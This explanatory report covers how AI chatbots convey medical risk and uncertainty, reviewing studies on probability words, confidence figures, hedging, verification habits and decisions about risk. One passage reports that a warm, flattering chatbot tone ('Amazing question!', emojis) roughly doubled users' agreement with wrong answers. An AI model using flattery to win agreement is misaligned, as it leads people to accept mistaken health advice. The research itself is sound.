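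Words can also make a risk seem too small. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never happen. For example, they might call an exam grade "improbable" if nobody got it, rather than if a few students did. A headache patient who reads that a bleed is "unlikely" may therefore conclude that she doesn't have one, even if she would say "unlikely" means nearly 20% when asked for a number.

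### What chatbots take the words to mean

People can ask a chatbot what "rare" means on a leaflet. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested this in March 2025 by putting simulated patient questions about ten probability terms to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied how serious the medical condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

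In the first experiment, each chatbot received 800 questions in ordinary language. Many of the answers contained no numerical interpretation:

| Chatbot | All questions | Serious conditions | Anxious questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

The odds that a chatbot would answer without giving a number were 4.63 times as high when the question was worded anxiously, and 3.25 times as high when it concerned a serious condition. A chatbot that left out the number half the time for calm questions would leave it out 82% of the time for anxious ones. The table implies that Claude left it out for about 19% of calm questions, less than half its rate for anxious ones.

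Anxious questions also got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Some worried patients may welcome a longer explanation, but these answers often left out the figure showing how large the danger was.

In the second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the chatbots to give a single probability for each term. The averages below come from calm questions about mild conditions and are shown beside the pooled human estimates and the European scale.

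| Term | European scale | People | Four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Unlikely | None | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| Possible | None | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Probable | None | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Likely | None | 71.9% | 69.1% |
| Usual | None | 75.4% | 42.0% |
| Very likely | None | 84.3% | 82.2% |

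The chatbots' average estimate for "rare" was 42 times the upper limit on the European scale. For "common", their estimates ranged from 16.5% (Claude) to 65.5% (Gemini), all above the scale's 10% upper limit. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, the estimate changed significantly with the patient's anxious wording or the severity of the condition.

Jackson and colleagues warn that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings because they interpret words such as "rare" more as lay people do than as the official scale defines them. For example, if a leaflet calls a dangerous reaction "rare" and a chatbot explains this as 4%, a patient may give up a drug that she needs.

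When the chatbot chooses the word for a risk, it helps to use that word as readers do. If the chatbot followed the European scale and wrote "rare" for a 0.1% risk, the average reader would still understand 10%, so the chatbot would have to give a number as well.

Newer models have replaced all four chatbots. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* comes closest to repeating the study with newer models. It asked 19 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 expressions. It left out "rare" and "common" and didn't use medical questions, so it doesn't show whether newer chatbots handle leaflets or anxious patients better.

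The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but tended to give them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50%.

If a model associates "unlikely" with a higher probability than its reader does, the word can falsely reassure the reader about a danger. The gap may be larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones like "likely", but the difference averaged only about two percentage points and could be due to chance. In the 2025 test, the chatbots gave "rare" a lower probability than people did, so a reader who always adjusted a chatbot's words in the same direction would sometimes make the error worse.

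The same research tested whether each model used words consistently. The model chose a word for a given probability and then, in a separate request, gave a probability for that word. The second probability differed from the first by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four smaller models, the average difference was above 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. GPT-5.5's average error is still far too large to show that its words distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

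A third comparison seems to show a much larger gap. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that "very likely" corresponds to 85.3% for people and 35.5% for GPT-4o. But when Jackson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o what "very likely" meant, its answers averaged 77%.

The two figures measure different things. Duan and colleagues chose the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. Their 35.5% is therefore an estimate of how often an answer containing "very likely" is correct, and a reader who gave such an answer an 85% chance of being correct would be badly overconfident. The exact values are doubtful, however, because "likely" came out at zero, which would mean that answers containing that word were never correct.

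### Turning a prediction into words

A chatbot may also have to describe a figure that another program calculated. A hospital's risk model might estimate a patient's chance of a severe allergic reaction, and a language model might then explain the estimate to the patient. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this step in July 2026 with nine language models, most of them small.

The researchers simulated predictions about six subjects, including floods, cancer and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) from a painkiller. Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value between 5% and 95%. The scatter represented the uncertainty of an estimate based on 50 to 950 past cases. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain"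 to "completely certain".

Most models usually chose the same phrases when given the same prediction again. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also scored how well the phrases matched the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. They checked whether stronger phrases went with higher values, and lowered a model's score if it left some phrases unused.

| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
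| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It made the same choice every time, and its words were on average only 8 percentage points away from the values experts give them. Poor performance on likelihood may therefore be mostly a problem with smaller models. Giving the models the central value and the number of past cases directly didn't improve their scores, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

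The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Every model used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimate was made to resemble one based on 50 cases or 950, a difference a patient would want to know about. But even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd way to describe them, yet models lost points for not using it. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread of the probabilities instead of the number of cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

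The lowest central value was 5%, so the test doesn't show which words the models would choose for a 0.1% chance of anaphylaxis. The models also had to choose from a list, whereas a chatbot can write the number.

### Whether a number is better than a word

The main objection to numbers is that they can make an estimate look more precise than the evidence supports. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* calls numbers the ideal format for probabilities because they are unambiguous and people can calculate with them. But it adds that people also put numbers on judgements without calculating them, and that these numbers tend to be overconfident. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives a figure such as "2.3%" without a source.

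Ancker and her colleagues cite a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each extra digit after the decimal point, up to three. Another finding in their reviews suggests that more digits make a risk seem larger. Rounding 2.3% to "about 2%" therefore loses little and probably helps.

Replacing the number with a word doesn't make readers more cautious about how precise the estimate is. A patient who reads "uncommon" still forms an idea of the size of the risk, and the average reader's 17.6% is much further from the painkiller's 1% than rounding could plausibly explain. Readers also can't tell from the word whether the estimate comes from a study of 10,000 people or from a guess.

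About a third of American adults have limited numerical skills, according to the University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*. But the psychologist Ellen Peters, whose research the article describes, has found that people often prefer to get numbers and are less likely to overestimate side effects when they get them. She and her co-authors advise doctors to use both words and numbers, as in "Headache is a common side effect and occurs in 7 percent of people."

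An upper limit such as "under 1%" may be harder for readers to use than a single rate. In one study that Ancker and her colleagues reviewed, a range such as "up to 1 in 100" made a risk seem larger than a single rate within that range, though the "1 in" form may have caused some of the difference. In another study, people were worse at picking out information from an upper limit than from a single rate.

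If a chatbot gives both a word and a number, their order can affect how readers understand the risk. The European food safety guidance describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people more often chose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly above and below the correct answer. When the number stood alone, their answers tended to be too low. The experiment tested only one word at one fairly high probability, so the best order for "rare" and 0.1% could differ.

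## How a confidence figure changes trust in an answer

A chatbot can also attach a confidence figure to an answer that doesn't mention risk. Someone might ask how much of a blood pressure drug to take and get a dose with "85% confident" underneath. The reader can't learn from this figure how dangerous a wrong dose would be.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study how people react to confidence figures. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has its own chatbot, at the time.

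### What readers think the percentage means

In March 2025 the team interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Each saw mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, in which one reply had high confidence and another low (85% and 30% in the version with percentages). All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant.

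Some interview participants took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had done the checking for her: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

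These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose the reply about the blood pressure drug contains 20 statements. A reader who takes 85% as the chance that the reply is right expects it to be right but knows it may not be. If she takes it as the share of statements that are accurate, she expects three of the 20 to be wrong, and one of them could be the dose. If she takes it as proof that the reply was checked, she has no reason to look anything up.

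A sample of eight young people can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because a number seemed more exact, although some found percentages vague without an explanation of where they came from. One said he would want 100% for his own health, which no honest system could offer. The participants would mostly forgive a system for giving a correct answer with low confidence, but would trust it much less after a wrong answer given with high confidence.

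### How far the figure moves belief

The experiment took place in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer, then rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a sliding block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

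The screenshots also differed in what came with the answer:

- nothing
- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, plus wording in the answer that expressed high or low confidence

Among people who saw some sign of confidence, high-confidence answers had an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect answers 3.62, so the confidence level affected belief about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect. Even low-confidence answers averaged above 3, the midpoint between "completely inaccurate" and "completely accurate".

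The 3.77 and 3.62 combine results for labels, bubbles, percentages and wording, but Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the format. Overall trust differed slightly between formats. It was highest with labels and lowest with percentages, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. No format produced significantly more or less trust than an answer with no indicator, but that comparison averages the high- and low-confidence versions, so a rise in trust from one could have cancelled out a fall from the other.

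The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. But a patient about to take 500 mg of labetalol doesn't get this feedback first, so the small effect measured before the feedback is the one that matters for her safety.

Trust also fell more after high confidence than after low confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err towards low confidence figures. The evidence for this is limited, since trust may have fallen further among people who saw high confidence partly because it started higher. Understating confidence is also harmful if it leads people to reject correct advice.

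Medical answers got slightly lower accuracy ratings, at 3.60 compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. People may be more sceptical when their health is at stake, but each topic had only one question, and only the medical answers included advice to consult a professional. Warren and colleagues also write that confidence indicators appeared less effective for medical topics, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high and low confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of general scepticism about the medical answer than of a weaker response to the confidence figure.

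The experiment measured only ratings, and participants didn't have to choose a dose or look anything up. It also assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the 85% and 30% figures didn't indicate which answers were right. The experiment therefore shows how much a figure can sway people, but not whether an accurate figure would help them.

### When people have to commit to an answer

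In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured what people did with an uncertain answer. In September 2023 they asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. All participants could also use any other source.

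One group saw the answers without any expression of doubt. A second group saw half of them begin with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw half begin with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI answers. This is the share of questions that each group got right:

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
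| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. People accepted 67% of the wrong answers when there were no hedges and 52% when half of the answers included "I'm not sure, but…". They accepted the right answers just as often in both cases, and overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% with the hedges. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

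Hedging didn't make the AI useful in this test. People without the AI scored 74.2%, mainly because they did much better on the questions it got wrong. Even with the more effective hedge, people did worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The AI was right only half the time, so a current model would probably do better in this comparison, but the result for wrong answers should still apply when a better system makes a mistake.

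The hedges had a much larger effect here than the confidence indicators had in the experiment with screenshots, even when both are measured by ratings instead of answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, people's confidence in the AI's answer averaged 3.88 on a five-point scale without "I'm not sure, but…" and 3.44 with it. That gap is about three times the 0.15 points in the other experiment.

Higher stakes are also an unlikely explanation, since the effect of high and low confidence didn't differ significantly between questions about labetalol dosage and snake plant care. The design of the task probably matters more. Kim and colleagues' participants saw eight answers and could compare hedged ones with plain ones, while each person in the larger experiment saw a single example. Kim and colleagues' hedges also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, where they were hard to miss,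 while most of the larger experiment's indicators sat below the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants also had to give their own answers, which gave them a reason to pay attention. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

### Relying less and judging better

A warning can reduce over-reliance just by making people distrust all of the system's answers. This helps them reject wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject right ones. Their judgment improves only if they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

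The AI was right on exactly half of the medical questions, so a person who always agreed or always disagreed with it would get four right. General distrust therefore can't raise the score, and the rise to 72.8% means that people in the "I'm not sure, but…" group got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

They did this even though Kim and colleagues had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people check the answers. People in this group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also did better than the group without hedges on unhedged wrong answers (43.6% against 33.0%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general.

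But random hedges have a cost. It shows most clearly in the group that saw the impersonal wording. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered the share of correct responses from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of about 12 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised the share from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of about 15 points. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = 15 × share wrong − 12 × share right

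At 50% accuracy, this is a gain of 1.5 points. If people reacted the same way to a system that is right 90% of the time, it would be a loss of about 9 points. The same calculation for "I'm not sure, but…" gives a loss of about 3 points. A system that is usually right therefore needs to hedge mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

Even a loss in accuracy might be worth accepting if some errors do more harm than others. Rejecting a correct dose may lead to a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, while accepting a dose five times too high may put someone in hospital. The reasoning behind the action threshold for going to hospital also applies to deciding whether to check an answer.

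*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, tested wording that did carry information about the answer. It defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answer and the model's own confidence in it. If the model's confidence is 60% and people's is 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. It defines the *discrimination gap* as the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

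When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. The smaller discrimination gap means that readers got closer to the model's own ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones, so they judged the answers better rather than just trusting them less. However, the gaps concern what people believed, so the result doesn't show that they would make better decisions. The benefit also depends on the model's internal confidence being a good guide to whether its answers are right.

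Steyvers and his colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the answer was no more accurate. A chatbot can therefore weaken the effect of a cautious phrase by following it with several paragraphs of explanation. This could be a particular problem for worried patients, since the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested gave them longer answers.

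### Confidence in parts of an answer

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. The chatbot may be right that labetalol treats high blood pressure but wrong about the dose. One interviewee suggested marking the doubtful passages so readers would know what to check.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this idea with 192 Americans, nearly all of them with university degrees and none with a medical job. The task closely followed the earlier one: eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, and 48 people saw each of four versions:

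- no uncertainty information
- one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Colouring individual words made people trust the AI more, raising their agreement with it from 67.4% to 73.0%, but it did not make them better at spotting mistakes. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong.

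One reason may be that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether the word is correct, so a wrong dose can go unmarked. A reader who sees only a few words in red may then feel reassured about the rest, including the dose.

The single percentage did not significantly affect agreement. It made people slightly less confident in their own final answers, and the diagram lowered their confidence more. None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

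The diagram also led people to check less. Without uncertainty information, people clicked a link for 55.7% of the answers and searched the web for 34.2%. With the diagram, these figures fell to 31.8% and 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, much as the interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer.

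The drop in searches may be less worrying than it looks, because it was mostly on questions the AI got right, as it should be with a useful confidence display. In a breakdown based on slightly different estimates, people searched on 15% of those questions with the diagram and 27% without it. On questions the AI got wrong, the rates were nearly the same, at 32% with the diagram and 33% without it. But people with the diagram also clicked far fewer links when the AI was wrong, and if they did choose better when to search, it didn't lead to more correct answers.

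Separate percentages for the parts of an answer can also look much more reassuring than the combined figure, which readers may not work out. Suppose a recommendation depends on five steps and the chatbot gives 90% confidence for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### Why hedges helped in one study and percentages didn't in the other

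The two experiments with yes-or-no questions used the same kind of task, the same source of questions and an AI that was right half the time, and both recorded people's final answers. The phrase "I'm not sure, but…" raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, while a percentage for the whole answer didn't raise it. The task, stakes and measure were nearly the same in both, so they can't explain much of this difference.

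The two studies used very different signals. Kim and colleagues added plain statements of doubt to half of the answers, regardless of the model's confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's own estimates without correcting them, and note that such estimates are often overconfident. When a wrong answer comes with a low uncertainty figure, users get no warning from it. Some participants noticed that the figures didn't match the quality of the answers and said they relied on the figures less.

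The participants also started from different levels of trust. When answers carried no sign of uncertainty, people accepted 67% of the wrong ones in the 2023 experiment and about half in the newer one, so the newer experiment had less over-reliance to reduce. Its participants had more education, and many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

Chance may also have played a part. Villavicencio and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of a given outcome. The rise from 63.9% to 72.8% in the earlier study multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.5, so the newer study could have missed an effect of that size. But it showed no sign of such an improvement, since accuracy was slightly lower in all three groups with uncertainty information than in the group without it.

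### Who checks the answer

Much of the benefit of a confidence figure depends on whether it leads people to check the answer. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% said they checked some answers but not all, while 14 people said they always checked and 39 said they never checked. They most commonly looked for more information online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what other people had written. They least commonly asked the chatbot for a confidence level or compared several chatbots.

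For health questions, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But people who want this information may not act on it, and 38.9% said high stakes led them to double-check.

People probably check sources less often than they say in surveys. In the 2023 experiment, people said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group. The researchers recorded clicks on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources.

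Seeing an AI answer also seems to discourage people from searching. People without the AI reported searching the internet for 93% of their responses, compared with 19% for people who saw its answers without hedges. Part of the difference arises because people with the AI had links to read, while the others had to find their own sources.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked which pages people opened rather than relying on self-reports. They asked 199 participants six multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three correct and three incorrect answers, without any confidence figure. Participants could question it further, search the web or use another AI system.

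Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 visited them for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to visit ordinary websites.

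Checking didn't reliably lead to the right answer. People who visited more non-AI websites were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites conflict. People who tended to consult other AI systems were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. They may therefore have been more accurate because of other differences between them and people who consult fewer systems. This makes the result weak evidence that a second chatbot is a good check, especially since different models often make the same mistakes.

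The chatbot's tone also affected agreement. Half of the participants used a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreement were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. When it was right, the effect was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues see warmth as a particular danger when the chatbot is mistaken, but it may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

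The warm tone had no significant effect on how often people chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Fewer than ten participants mentioned the tone when they explained how they decided whether to trust the chatbot.

A confidence figure might do little for people who check every answer or none. It could do more for the other 54 participants, who visited ordinary websites for some questions but not others. To help them, the figure would have to be lower for wrong answers, and they would have to understand that a high figure doesn't mean someone has already checked the answer.

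## How people act on stated risks to their own bodies

Someone who understands a risk figure, checks it and believes it still has to decide what to do. Under the threshold rule, a 5% chance of a bleed should carry fifty times as much weight as a 0.1% chance. But when people fear for their bodies, the size of a probability often seems to affect their decisions much less than that. Most of the evidence comes from research on electric shocks, drugs and storms that did not involve AI.

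### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or a $20 penalty. Some faced a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance. These were the median answers:

| To avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

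People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a cash penalty when it was almost certain as when it was very unlikely, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid an electric shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the difference by arguing that some outcomes are *affect-rich*, meaning that thinking about them stirs strong feelings. Someone who pictures the shock is afraid even if it is unlikely, and a higher probability adds little to the fear.

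The same figures suggest that people put extra value on eliminating a risk entirely. If one person had given both answers about the shock, she would have valued cutting the chance from 99% to 1% at $3 and removing the last 1% at $7. Different people gave the two answers, so this is only a rough illustration. A headache patient who thinks this way may find the 0.15% chance of a bleed that remains after a clear early scan almost as frightening as the 5% chance before it, and she may keep asking for tests until somebody tells her the risk is zero.

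How far the theory holds is uncertain. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a different experiment from the same paper, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, 35% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 70% when there was a 1% chance of getting it. Among 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 51% and 47%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a database of replications, lists no other attempt. The failed replication is a reason to doubt the general theory, but it didn't repeat the shock experiment.

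The evidence about drug side effects is better. For *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then saw pairs of imaginary drugs and chose one drug from each pair. They also chose between pairs of gambles in which the prices they had named replaced the side effects.

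Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. A drug with a 15% chance of causing fever then has an average cost to her of 3 francs, and a drug with a 10% chance of causing insomnia has an average cost of 2.50. She will choose the second drug if she takes the probabilities into account, but if she considers only how bad each side effect would be, she will choose the first because she minds a fever less.

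The students chose the option with the lower average cost in 61.0% of the money problems but only 49.4% of the drug problems. On average, they reversed 46.4% of their choices between the two versions. Some of these reversals must be noise, since people rarely answer such questions the same way twice. But Pachur and colleagues modelled the choices and found that more people ignored the probabilities in the drug problems. In a later experiment, people also gave less attention to the probabilities of side effects. All of these choices were hypothetical.

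People can also underreact to small probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews research in which people treated probabilities near zero as no risk at all. People also tend to underestimate a danger after many occasions on which nothing happened, as a driver might after taking an icy shortcut all winter without an accident. "A 1% chance of a bleed" could therefore lead one reader to demand needless tests and another to go to bed without seeking care.

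### Probabilities in weather warnings

LeClerc tested whether stating a probability helps people take precautions at the right time. He had 304 students at the University of Washington play the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one-sixth, or about 17%. Students who played well earned a few dollars.

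All of the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, some saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), and some got a computer's advice on whether to salt. These are the results for students who started with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts:

| Added to the temperature | Average daily loss compared with the best policy | Salted when they shouldn't have | Didn't salt when they should have |
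|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

The last two columns cover only days with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing, where the decision was close. Students who saw a probability made better decisions overall, while those who got only advice did not do significantly better than those who got nothing.

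But the percentage also made students less likely to take a precaution that was barely worthwhile. They failed to salt on 65% of the days when the chance of freezing was slightly above the threshold, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance of freezing probably seemed too low to justify the expense. The few students in the percentage group who described a cutoff put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Among the 226 students whose strategies LeClerc classified, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

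A similar mistake could be dangerous for the headache patient. A 1% chance of a bleed is twice the 0.5% threshold in the earlier example, but it sounds even smaller than 20%. The chance of freezing in this comparison was never below 10%, so the results don't show how people respond to a probability as low as 1%.

The benefit of stating a probability also depended on how accurate the first forecasts were. When students started with the less accurate forecasts, those who saw probabilities did no better than those who didn't. Their decisions and trust stayed worse even after the forecasts improved. If the same is true of chatbots, a few bad answers early on could lead someone to disregard good estimates later.

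*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) summarises a wider set of such experiments. Joslyn concludes that numbers help people tell when they need a precaution, whether or not they have higher education. She supervised LeClerc's research, so her summary isn't independent of his results.

Evidence from real storms is much less controlled. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death". In a survey after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, only a third of respondents in New York's lowest-lying zone said they had left. But people who stayed may have had reasons unrelated to how the warnings were worded, and nobody gave a comparable group a numerical probability instead.

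### When nothing happens after a warning

One reason people ignore warnings may be that earlier ones were *false alarms*, meaning that no harm followed. LeClerc studied false alarms in another version of the game, using data from 354 students over 60 days. The $5,000 penalty put the correct threshold for salting at a 20% chance of freezing. The computer advised salting once the chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group.

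The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 days. The table shows what always following the advice would have cost, with the missed freezes and total costs calculated from LeClerc's counts.

| Advised salting from | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
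| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but leaves more freezes without a warning. With a 40% cutoff, the computer gave only eight false alarms, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and following it cost people the most.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, report that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Reducing false alarms slightly, from 64% to 60% of warnings, had no significant effect on decisions or on how closely people followed the advice. Adding the chance of freezing to the advice had a larger effect. With the cutoff at 20%, people who saw the probability followed the advice more closely, and their average expected loss was about $59 a day lower.

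Good advice about a rare danger produces many more false alarms than the computer did. If a chatbot correctly sends people with a 1% risk of a bleed to hospital, 99 of every 100 will learn they don't have one. People told only "go to hospital now" may then conclude that the chatbot was wrong and ignore it next time, but they have less reason to do so if it also told them that one person in 100 has a bleed. LeClerc offers a similar explanation for why probabilities helped when forecasts were inaccurate, but he didn't test it on medical advice.

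### Advice without a number

The best-known experiments on chatbots' health advice focused on what people should do next and gave no one a probability. Such advice still implies a risk. "See a doctor within two days" makes sense only if the chance that waiting will cause serious harm is below the action threshold, which is 0.5% in the headache example. The reader sees neither number, so she can't tell whether the advice reflects a small danger or an expensive trip.

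*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the Oxford experiment that included the two headache messages. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about people with conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed in the brain. Participants had to choose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each scenario.

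Three groups each used a chatbot based on one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

Across all four groups, people chose the right next step 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on this measure. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

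The models did better when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenarios directly, without users. GPT-4o chose the right next step 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. So even someone who gave a model every detail and followed its advice would often have chosen wrongly.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could say.

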